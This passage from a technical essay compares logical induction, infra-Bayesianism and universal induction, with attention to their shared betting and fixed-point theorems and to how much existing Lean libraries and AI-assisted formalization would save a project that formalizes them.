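Infra-Bayesian learning theory has developed along other lines. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study problems where a hypothesis gives a set of possible distributions for each decision. In one of their examples, a hypothesis recommends one action in each state and guarantees only that

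expected reward + expected value of f(next state) ≥ c,

for some function f and number c. It makes no claim about the other actions. The distributions that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is a much simpler object than the set of environments that programs can compute.

The standard of success also differs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), which studies a simpler problem without states, compares the learner with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. If that hypothesis guarantees an average reward of 0.6 for the best action, a learner that earns 0.6 has no regret, even if another action would have earned 0.8 on the data that occurred. Such regret bounds can hold uniformly over a class of hypotheses, with no prior and therefore no weights wᵢ. A formal proof would need probability theory and convex geometry, but no universal semimeasure.

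## Forecasting by betting when the models are incomplete

Infra-Bayesianism is more closely related to logical induction than to universal induction. *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (Kosoy, 2017) removes the logic from the construction of a logical inductor and keeps the betting. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) uses the result to predict data whose distribution is known only to lie in a convex set. Infra-Bayesianism later adopted hypotheses of this kind, which specify a convex set of distributions. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2018), describes the work as evidence that the methods of logical induction are useful for predicting sequences unrelated to logic.

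### Logical induction without logic

Kosoy starts from a compact space X of outcomes, such as the infinite bit sequences. The prices on day n are a single probability measure on X. A shrinking sequence of closed sets X₀ ⊇ X₁ ⊇ … takes the place of the deductive process, and Xₙ contains the outcomes still possible on day n. A trader's bet is a function β(μ, x), continuous in the day's prices μ and in the outcome x, that gives the payout if the outcome is x. The bet costs its expected payout under μ, so the trader's gain is

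V(μ, x) = β(μ, x) − E_μ[β(μ, ·)].

A share in a sentence is a special case, since its payout depends on only finitely many bits of x.

The budgeter carries over almost unchanged. It scales bets by the same formula, but takes a maximum over a compact set of outcomes where Garrabrant and colleagues check finitely many truth assignments. The trading firm also carries over, and it can use any positive weights for which the weighted budgets have a finite sum. In the forecasting paper, the kth trader has weight 1/k² and its copy with budget b has weight 1/b³, so the firm can lose at most (π²/6)², or about $2.71.

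The market maker changes more. It must find a μ at which V(μ, x) ≤ 0 for every x, which means that μ must put all its probability on the outcomes where the bet pays most. Suppose the outcome is one bit, and at price p the trader buys 0.7 − p shares of "1". The bet pays most on 1 if p is below 0.7 and on 0 if p is above 0.7, and it pays nothing either way at 0.7. Consider the map from p to the probabilities of "1" under distributions on the best outcomes. Its value is 1 below 0.7, 0 above 0.7, and the whole interval [0, 1] at 0.7, so the fixed point is 0.7. Brouwer's theorem does not cover set-valued maps like this one, and the space of measures usually has infinitely many dimensions. Kosoy therefore uses the Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan theorem, which extends Kakutani's theorem for set-valued maps to infinite dimensions.

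A formal proof could avoid set-valued maps. Choose a probability measure λ that gives every nonempty open set a positive probability, let V⁺ be the positive part of V, and let c be the integral of V⁺ with respect to λ. The map

μ ↦ (μ + V⁺λ)/(1 + c)

is continuous and moves probability toward outcomes where the trader would gain. At a fixed point, V⁺λ = cμ. If c were positive, μ would put all its probability on outcomes where the trader gains, but the trader's expected gain under μ is always zero. So c is 0, and by continuity V is nowhere positive. This argument needs only Schauder's theorem, the infinite-dimensional version of Brouwer's, which AI systems have already proved in Lean.

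In forecasting, the prices also have to depend on the observations. Kosoy uses a selection theorem to choose the fixed points so that the forecast is a measurable function of the history. If each observation has finitely many possible values, there are finitely many histories of each length and any choice is measurable, so a first formal version could omit the selection theorem.

Kosoy ignores computation. The traders have no time limit, there is no search for rational prices, and the theorem states only that suitable forecasts exist. Formally proving the theorem would not by itself produce a logical inductor, because a logical inductor's prices have to be computable.

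### Incomplete models and the forecasting theorem

An incomplete model is a convex set M of probability measures on infinite sequences of observations. One of Kosoy's examples is a sensor with three possible readings that gives a uniformly random reading 30 percent of the time. Each reading therefore has a probability of at least 0.1 at every step, whatever the sensor is observing, and the model is the set of all measures with this property.

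The main theorem states that for any countable collection of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster with the following guarantee. For every model M in the collection, if some measure in M generates the data, then with probability 1 the distance between the forecast and Mₙ tends to 0. Mₙ is the model after n observations. When there are finitely many possible observations, it is the closure of the set of conditional distributions of those members of M that gave the observations a positive probability. Several models can be true of the same data, and the forecast then approaches all of them. The true measure can be far more complex than any model, and it can even depend on the forecasts.

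The distance is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, rescaled at every step. Without rescaling, the theorem would be trivial, because any two forecasts that respect the first n observations get closer as n grows. In one natural rescaling, two sequences that first differ at the next observation are at distance 1, and two that first differ k observations later are at distance 2⁻ᵏ. Errors about the distant future therefore add little to the distance. Bayesian forecasts converge in total variation, which doesn't give distant errors less weight. An earlier post, *learning incomplete models using dominant markets*, leaves open whether forecasts for incomplete models can also converge in total variation.

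Suppose the even bits of the data are always 0 and the odd bits are arbitrary. The model M contains every measure that gives this pattern probability 1. Let p be the forecast probability that the next even bit is 1. A trader buys max(0, p − 0.05) shares of "0" at 1 − p dollars each and gains p · max(0, p − 0.05) dollars, which is at least half a cent whenever p is 0.1 or more. The trader never loses on these data and never risks more than a dollar at a time, so the market must keep its total profit finite, and p can reach 0.1 only finitely often. Traders with thresholds below 0.05 force p to converge to 0, even if an adversary chooses the odd bits after seeing the forecasts.

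For most models no bet is sure to win. Suppose the forecast μ is a distance r > ε from Mₙ. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, there is a function f, with absolute value below r − ε, whose expected value under every member of Mₙ exceeds its expected value under μ by more than r(r − ε)/2. A trader who bets on f has an expected gain of at least ε/2 times the size of the bet, whichever member is true. To limit its risk, the trader makes a new bet only when its unresolved bets leave its total worth uncertain by at most $1, much like the trader in logical induction that waits for each proof.

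With probability 1, such a trader's losses stay bounded, and its winnings are unbounded if its bet sizes have an infinite sum. The market prevents unbounded winnings, so the sum is finite, and in the limit r is at most ε. Including a trader for each model and each ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on proves the theorem.

### What a Solomonoff predictor learns from the same data

If the odd bits come from a computable source, Solomonoff's theorem covers the whole sequence and the predictor learns the 0s. The theorem guarantees nothing when the odd bits are arbitrary. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) first proved the results about copied bits mentioned earlier, which also hold for 0s: the normalized predictor learns them, but the unnormalized one can fail. It fails only because its probabilities for 0 and 1 can sum to less than 1, since the probability it gives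 the wrong bit still tends to 0.

Lattimore and colleagues could not give a rate of convergence, and they left open the case of probabilistic rules, such as the rule that each even-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.3. Kosoy's theorem covers this rule, because the measures that satisfy it form a convex set.

This might suggest that learning convex sets requires a market, but Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that domination can be enough. Kusum's predictor dominates every measure generated by programs that consult a reflective oracle. Unlike the usual class of semimeasures, this class contains every hypothesis that a program can compute from the predictor's own forecasts. Suppose a model sets computable lower and upper limits on the probability that the next bit is a 1. (For the data above, both limits are 0 at even positions, and at odd positions they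 are 0 and 1.) Kusum constructs a hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecast, except that it moves any forecast outside the limits to the nearest one. The predictor dominates this hypothesis, which bounds its excess log loss. It follows that the squared distances between the forecasts and the permitted interval have an expected total of at most

(K + C) · (ln 2)/2,

where K is the length of the shortest description of the limits and C is a constant. If K + C is 10 bits, the total is at most about 3.5, so on average the forecast misses the interval by more than 0.1 at most 346 times. Kosoy's theorem has no comparable number.

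Kusum's result is narrower in other ways. The limits must be computable and can concern only the next bit or an event within a fixed number of bits, whereas Kosoy's models can constrain the whole future and need not be computable. The result also still needs a fixed-point theorem, because the proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem. Even so, it weakens the idea that only the two later theories share the groundwork for learning convex sets, because universal induction can provide part of that groundwork once its class of hypotheses is large enough.

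### Which parts of infra-Bayesianism use the market

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy again use a market, and they credit logical induction as one of their inspirations. Their estimator has a bettor for each model and sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor whose model is true profits on average when the odds are far from that model. With 1,000 models, each bettor starts with 1/2,000 of the wealth, so its wealth can grow at most 2,000-fold. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates' total squared Hellinger distance from a true model is at most ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of models. Hellinger distance measures how much two distributions differ. For 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 12.2.

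Almost all the remaining wealth belongs to a bettor who bets that rewards will be lower than forecast. This bettor is included because a forecast can be consistent with a true model and still be too optimistic. For example, if the model guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 and the real average is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the model but too high.

This market needs no fixed-point theorem. An informal note, *on the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers*, explains how to avoid one. Finding a general market's fixed point is often as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. But if every trader's bet follows the downward slope of a convex function, the market balances where the sum of those functions is smallest. Suppose one model requires p ≥ 0.6 and another requires p ≤ 0.3, with weights 1/2 and 1/4. For p between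 0.3 and 0.6, the function to minimize is

½(0.6 − p)² + ¼(p − 0.3)²,

and its minimum is at p = 0.5, where the first trader buys 0.1 shares and the second sells 0.1. The 2025 estimator works this way, with squared Hellinger distances.

The market only produces the estimate. A separate algorithm chooses actions by weighing possible regret against what each action would reveal, and it accepts estimates from any method that satisfies two error bounds. Infra-Bayesianism does not need a market for infradistributions, their dualities, the existence of optimal policies or the theorem that an optimal policy for a prior learns every law. Kosoy's forecasting theorem also uses a different update rule, which conditions each distribution in a model separately and omits the constant that keeps an infra-Bayesian agent consistent with its plans. Logical induction therefore contributed a way to learn which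 convex sets are true, but not the theory of how an agent should act on them.

### A common betting theorem

The market maker's main step is older than either theory. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (2007) credits Levin and Takemura with a version for single bits, and *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice* (2010) traces a variant to work on algorithmic randomness by Levin, who also put universal induction on a rigorous footing. The intermediate value theorem is enough for the single-bit version, as it is for a market in a single sentence. *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts* (2010) extends Levin's lemma to set-valued bets, just as Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's.

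A formal library could state the common part as two theorems. The first is that prices exist: for any compact metric space X and any continuous bet V, some μ satisfies V(μ, x) ≤ 0 for every x.

The second is about accounting. Give trader i a weight wᵢ > 0, and suppose that its worth Vᵢ never falls below −bᵢ in any outcome still possible. Let B be the sum of all the wᵢbᵢ, and suppose that the traders' combined weighted worth never exceeds E. Then

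Vᵢ + bᵢ ≤ (B + E)/wᵢ.

To prove this, add up wⱼ(Vⱼ + bⱼ) over all traders j. The sum is at most B + E and no term is negative, so no single term exceeds B + E. This is the mixture lemma again, and the theorem covers all four constructions:

| Construction | How the prices arise | B | E | Limit on Vᵢ + bᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of probability measures | Weighted average | 1 | 0 | 1/wᵢ |
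| Logical inductor | Search near a fixed point | 2 | 1 | 3/wᵢ |
| Forecaster for incomplete models | Exact fixed point | 2.71 | 0 | 2.71/wᵢ |
| Estimator for N robust models | Minimum of a convex function | 1 | 0 | 2N |

The trader in the first row is the gambler described earlier, who bets against a mixture. The logarithm of the gambler's limit is the bound on excess log loss.

The first theorem also specializes to both settings. For forecasting, X is the set of sequences that continue the observations so far. For logical induction, X is the set of propositionally consistent worlds, and the price of a sentence is the probability that it is true. The prices of φ and "not φ" would then add up to $1 every day, which the definition does not require. A project would still have to add the search for rational prices and construct the traders for each setting. The traders would be built from efficient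 programs for logical induction, and from the Hahn–Banach theorem for incomplete models.

Neither theorem involves programs or semimeasures, so both would still work if the universal-induction library were deleted. They belong to the shared general library, one of the five levels of reuse.

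## How much work reuse would save

Nobody appears to have formalized logical induction or infra-Bayesianism in any proof assistant. In late 2026, searches of preprints, Reservoir, the Lean chat archive, GitHub and the alignment forums found no machine-checked definition of a logical inductor or an infradistribution. The searches did not cover Isabelle's proof archive or the code inside GitHub repositories, so an unannounced project may exist.

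Lean Pool, an archive maintained by AI agents, lists neither logical induction nor infra-Bayesianism. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) reports that the agents search daily for finished Lean projects to import, and that the archive had 211 by September 2026. Some cover material that the two theories need, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, linear programming duality, and the existence of Nash equilibria via Brouwer's theorem. The archive accepts only complete proofs of named results, so it would not include a half-finished formalization of logical induction.

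Infra-Bayesianism does at least have ordinary software. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents agents that plan with a-measures on finite problems. Running such code can show that a formula gives the wrong answer in some example, but it can't prove a theorem about all infradistributions.

With no formal version of either theory to examine, the deletion test has to rely on the published definitions and proofs.

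### General probability in Mathlib

Infra-Bayesianism and AIXI both need probability distributions over infinite histories. Mathlib constructs these from Markov kernels, which *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) illustrates with the weather. Suppose good weather follows a good day with probability 0.8 and a bad day with probability 0.4. The kernel is the rule that turns today's weather into a distribution for tomorrow's. Composing it with itself gives a forecast for the day after tomorrow, so after a good day the probability of good weather two days later is 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.72.

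Degenne's work on kernels is about 10,000 lines long and is meant for general probability theory. A kernel in Mathlib can assign measures of any total mass, and a Markov kernel is one whose measures all have mass 1. An environment that loses probability therefore already fits the definition of a kernel.

One of the main results is the disintegration theorem, which splits the joint distribution of two variables into a distribution for the first and a kernel for the second given the first. Infra-Bayesianism has its own version, with a more restricted use. Mathlib's version is about single measures, so the infra-Bayesian version would need a new proof.

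Distributions over infinite histories come from the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which Marion added to Mathlib in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (2025). Suppose that for every n, a kernel maps the first n steps of a history to a distribution for the next step. By the theorem, exactly one kernel maps a starting point to a distribution over infinite histories and agrees with all the finite stages. An agent's history alternates between actions, drawn from the policy, and observations, drawn from the environment. Marion's version handles this alternation because it allows a different space at each step. An older version in Isabelle uses the same space throughout.

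The infra-Bayesian *proof section to an introduction to credal sets and infra* assumes such distributions exist when it shows that small changes in policy have small effects. A formal version would cite Marion's theorem there and add the worst case over a credal set, which Mathlib doesn't have.

Universal induction could use the same theorem to turn a semimeasure ν into a probability measure on finite and infinite strings. After the string x, the kernel gives the symbols 0 and 1 the probabilities ν(x0)/ν(x) and ν(x1)/ν(x), and gives the remaining probability to the extra "end" symbol described earlier. (If ν(x) = 0, any distribution works.) Universal induction and infra-Bayesianism would therefore both import the theorem from Mathlib rather than from each other.

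Rebuilding this material would take more than translating a textbook proof into Lean. On paper, (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) are the same, but Lean treats them as different types, and the obvious way of chaining many kernels together doesn't make sense. Marion avoided this problem by using kernels that take a history up to time a to a history up to time b. If b is earlier than a, the kernel cuts the history off at b. Composing the kernel from a to b with the one from b to c then gives the one from a to c with no conversions, provided that a ≤ b ≤ c. Anyone who imports the theorem also gets this solution.

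### The deletion test for both theories

| Theory | Ingredient | Existing formal material | Level of reuse | Rewrite after deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Sentences and worlds | Formalized Formal Logic | Shared general library | No |
| Logical induction | Listing polynomial-time traders | Programs and Turing machines in Mathlib | Shared general library | No |
| Logical induction | Fixed point for the prices | Lyu and Li's proof of Brouwer's theorem | Shared general library | No |
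| Logical induction | Weighted sum of traders | Infinite sums in Mathlib | Shared general library; same proof idea for the weights | No |
| Logical induction | Budgeter and trading firm | None | New work | No |
| Logical induction | Comparison with the universal semimeasure | Milovanov's library | Direct import | Yes |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Measures and convex sets | Mathlib | Shared general library | No |
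| Infra-Bayesianism | Convex separation | Hahn–Banach theorems in Mathlib | Shared general library | No |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Weak compactness | Weak convergence in Mathlib | Shared general library | No |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Infinite histories | Ionescu-Tulcea theorem in Mathlib | Shared general library | No |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Weighted sum of regrets | Sums in Mathlib | Shared general library; same proof idea for the weights | No |
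| Infra-Bayesianism | Updating and the worst case | None | New work | No |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Simplicity prior over laws | Prefix complexity in Milovanov's library | Direct import | Yes |

Only two rows would need rewriting, and neither theory needs them for its central definitions and theorems. Most of the effort would probably go into the rows marked "new work", and the universal induction formalization wouldn't reduce that work.

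The test misses reuse by copying, which both people and AI systems can do. A copied lemma still works after its source is deleted, even though copying it saved someone the time of writing it. Copying is common among AI systems. Ilin cites an audit of solutions to lean-eval problems that compared their declarations with those in several repositories, leaving out ordinary package imports. More solutions had declarations matching Lean Pool's than any other repository's. Copying would help most with a lemma that needs few definitions from the library around it. It would help less with the universal semimeasure, since the copy would have to include the machines and encodings.

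### What a saved lemma is worth

The formalization of de Finetti's theorem is a useful measure of the work involved because the theorem belongs to the same part of mathematics as much of infra-Bayesianism. Under the theorem, an infinite sequence of random variables whose joint distribution doesn't depend on their order behaves as if someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn every value from it independently. Freer (2026), in *Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4*, proved the theorem in three ways, in over 42,000 lines of Lean, with extensive help from Claude and GPT models. According to Freer's announcement, *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem* (2026), the project contains 667 theorems and lemmas and took a little under three months, which works out to about 65 lines per result and more than seven results a day.

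Mathlib supplied much of each proof, but Freer had to fill a significant gap in every one. The first proof needed a theory of martingales that run backwards in time, and the third needed machinery to apply the mean ergodic theorem. An infra-Bayesian project would probably run into similar gaps in the general libraries too.

*Clawristotle* (2026) gives costs in dollars for two projects in which humans chose the theorem, fixed the definitions and audited the final statement, while AI agents wrote the code:

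| Project | Lines of Lean | Days | Cost of AI use | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady states of a plasma equation | 10,445 | 10 | About $6,300 | About $0.60 |
| Grothendieck's vanishing theorem | 5,061 | 35 | About $15,000 | About $2.96 |

The second project came later and was half as long, yet it cost more than twice as much. If replacing everything the domination theorems import from Milovanov's library took 5,000 lines, a number nobody has measured, it would cost between $3,000 and $15,000 at the two projects' rates per line. These figures exclude human time and vary too much for a forecast, but they suggest that an import of this size saves a project some weeks of work and does not determine whether the project is possible.

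AI systems have also become good at proving that a trader runs in polynomial time by constructing its Turing machine, a step that looked laborious a few sections ago. Axiom Prover has solved a problem on lean-eval's leaderboard that was to prove that two n-digit numbers can be multiplied in time proportional to n log n. The formal statement uses Mathlib's time-bounded Turing machines, so the proof has to supply a machine and bound its running time. The multiplication algorithm is much more intricate than the traders that Garrabrant and colleagues use.

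An import also needs maintenance. When Lean Pool moved from a test version of Lean 4.34.0 to the final one, 97 of its 191 projects stopped compiling, according to Ilin. AI agents repaired 95 of them. The two they failed to repair at first included the incompleteness theorems, which a formal theory of logical induction might well cite. Fixing the import to one version of the code, as Hou did, avoids this problem but misses later improvements. The documentation of *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4* mentions branches for earlier Lean releases, which makes it easier to find a version that matches another library. But for something as short as the mixture lemma, keeping two projects on compatible versions would take more work than proving the lemma again.

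### Cheap proofs and agreed definitions

If proofs keep getting easier to produce, reuse may hardly matter. In June 2026 an OpenAI mathematician announced that one of the company's models had formalized a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős. The model wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, about half as much as Mathlib had accumulated in nine years, including proofs of some hard theorems of number theory that the formalization required. A system like that could presumably write its own theory of semimeasures in an afternoon without using Milovanov's. This would avoid version conflicts and the work of generalizing lemmas beyond binary strings.

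The usual reply is that someone still has to decide what to prove. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* state that the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee is that a statement means what the mathematician meant. A checked proof of the wrong statement is useless, however little work it took. The record of AI provers is weaker evidence about this part of the work, because lean-eval selects problems that people can state mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions and perhaps a page of setup. The multiplication theorem takes a few lines to state, but stating that every deductive process has a logical inductor requires first defining worlds, markets, expressible features, traders and exploitation, and a mistake in any of these definitions changes the theorem.

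A 2026 case involving natural latents shows how a second definition can be useful. Researchers in agent foundations use natural latents to describe what two observables X and Y have in common. A natural latent is a variable that makes X and Y nearly independent once its value is known, and that can be approximately determined from either X or Y alone. A latent can be a deterministic function of X and Y, or it can include randomness of its own. Two researchers believed they had proved that there is always a deterministic latent whose total error is at most nine times that of any other latent, but a step in the proof was invalid. One of them then spent about a month getting AI systems to prove the claim in Lean. The resulting proof gives a factor of 1,771 instead of nine. The researcher had not read it very carefully and declined to write it out in prose.

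Whether the result was correct therefore depended on the formal statement. Another researcher had independently written a formal statement of the same conjecture by hand before the proof was public. With a small amount of connecting code, the AI's proof also proved this second statement. That would have failed if the first statement had contained an extra assumption missing from the second. The check would still succeed if both statements contained the same mistake, or if the second were weaker than the first. But readers can rely on it without understanding the proof.

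A small change to the theorem's statement can make it false. The theorem compares total errors. A stronger version would require the deterministic latent to leave X and Y at least as close to independent as the random one does, and then compare only the remaining errors. This version fails in the following example. Let X be a fair bit and let Y equal X, except that it flips with probability 0.1. Consider a random latent that reveals X with probability 0.01 and otherwise reveals nothing. It leaves X and Y very slightly less dependent than they were, and the uncertainty about the latent given Y contributes an error of only 0.0047 bits. A constant latent reveals nothing, so it narrowly fails the requirement, and every other deterministic latent has an error of at least 0.469 bits. The ratio is 100, and it grows without limit as the random latent reveals X less often. The constant latent does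 satisfy the original theorem, because its total error is almost the same as that of the random one.

Another slip occurred in a later proof, which covered any number of observables. Its author had looked over the formal definitions and was satisfied with them, but they described latents that can be worked out from all but one of the observables. The author had meant latents that can be worked out from any single observable, noticed the mistake while answering someone's question, and then extended the proof.

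AI reviewers do not yet remove the need for this kind of care. Lean Pool used them to judge whether formal statements match the results they are meant to express. Ilin found 69 pairs of reports in which both reports covered the same submission. Only 37 pairs agreed, although the code may have changed between reports in some cases. In *Tau Ceti*, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative's library that AI systems write from human plans, the organizers start by assuming that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy. They expect trust to grow as people prove more theorems from the definitions and connect them to other mathematics.

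This reply is right about definitions in general, but it supports work on universal induction less than it seems to. The definitions most in need of agreement are those of traders and exploitation in logical induction, and of infradistributions and laws in infra-Bayesianism, and universal induction has none of them. Appel and Kosoy changed their minds about three times over which upper completion to use in infra-Bayesianism, because each kept turning out to work better in some new setting. Somebody would still have to make such choices, even if an AI system that proves theorems quickly made it faster to try both options.

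The universal semimeasure M is the one important definition that universal induction contributes, and a mismatch between two versions of it would be easy to repair. Suppose a logical induction project defined its own version M′ instead of importing M. Both are lower semicomputable and dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so each dominates the other. If M ≥ cM′ and the limiting prices satisfy P∞ ≥ CM, then P∞ ≥ CcM′, so the theorem holds for M′ with a different constant. Strict domination carries over in the same way. Importing M would save the project from proving this and readers from checking a second definition.

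### Names, tests and experience

An existing library also provides a settled vocabulary, which is one of the benefits the deletion test doesn't measure. Probability textbooks use "composition" and "product" for several different operations on kernels, but in Lean each operation needs its own name. Degenne calls one of them the composition-product, and Marion adopted the name although it isn't standard. Whoever writes the first infra-Bayesian library would have to choose between the older vocabulary of infradistributions and the newer one of supracontributions, and later projects would probably keep that choice. Milovanov's library already has such conventions for semimeasures, but *ic theory*, a Lean project on the theory of incremental compression, has its own wrapper for the universal machine and its own encodings of strings and pairs. Anyone who wanted to combine theorems from the two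 would first have to show that the encodings match.

Definitions also improve with use, in ways that are hard to plan. Degenne at first took the composition-product as the basic operation on kernels and derived ordinary composition from it. This restricted composition unnecessarily, because the composition-product requires a kind of finiteness that composition doesn't. Degenne then rebuilt the theory with composition as the basic operation. A new library for credal sets will probably go through a few such revisions, and experience with semimeasures would prevent only some of them.

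Proving one theorem in several ways can also test an interface. Freer's three proofs share their last part, so each had to reach exactly the same intermediate statement, and a mistake in one proof had a good chance of showing up as a mismatch with that statement. A logical induction project could similarly state the existence of suitable prices once, prove it both from Brouwer's theorem and from the more general result about measures, and build the rest on the common statement. Milovanov's release checks include a separate collection of counterexamples. It would be worth making a similar collection for the many near-misses in infra-Bayesianism, such as the function for which no distribution attains the worst case.

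The contributors' experience may be the most useful thing to carry over. Someone who has formalized semimeasures knows how to handle infinite sums, partial functions and approximation from below, and would learn the definition of a trader faster than a newcomer would. Part of this experience can now also be passed to AI systems. Freer turned the lessons of the de Finetti project into a reusable set of instructions for coding agents. But a person or an agent could learn much of this from any large formalization project in probability or computability.
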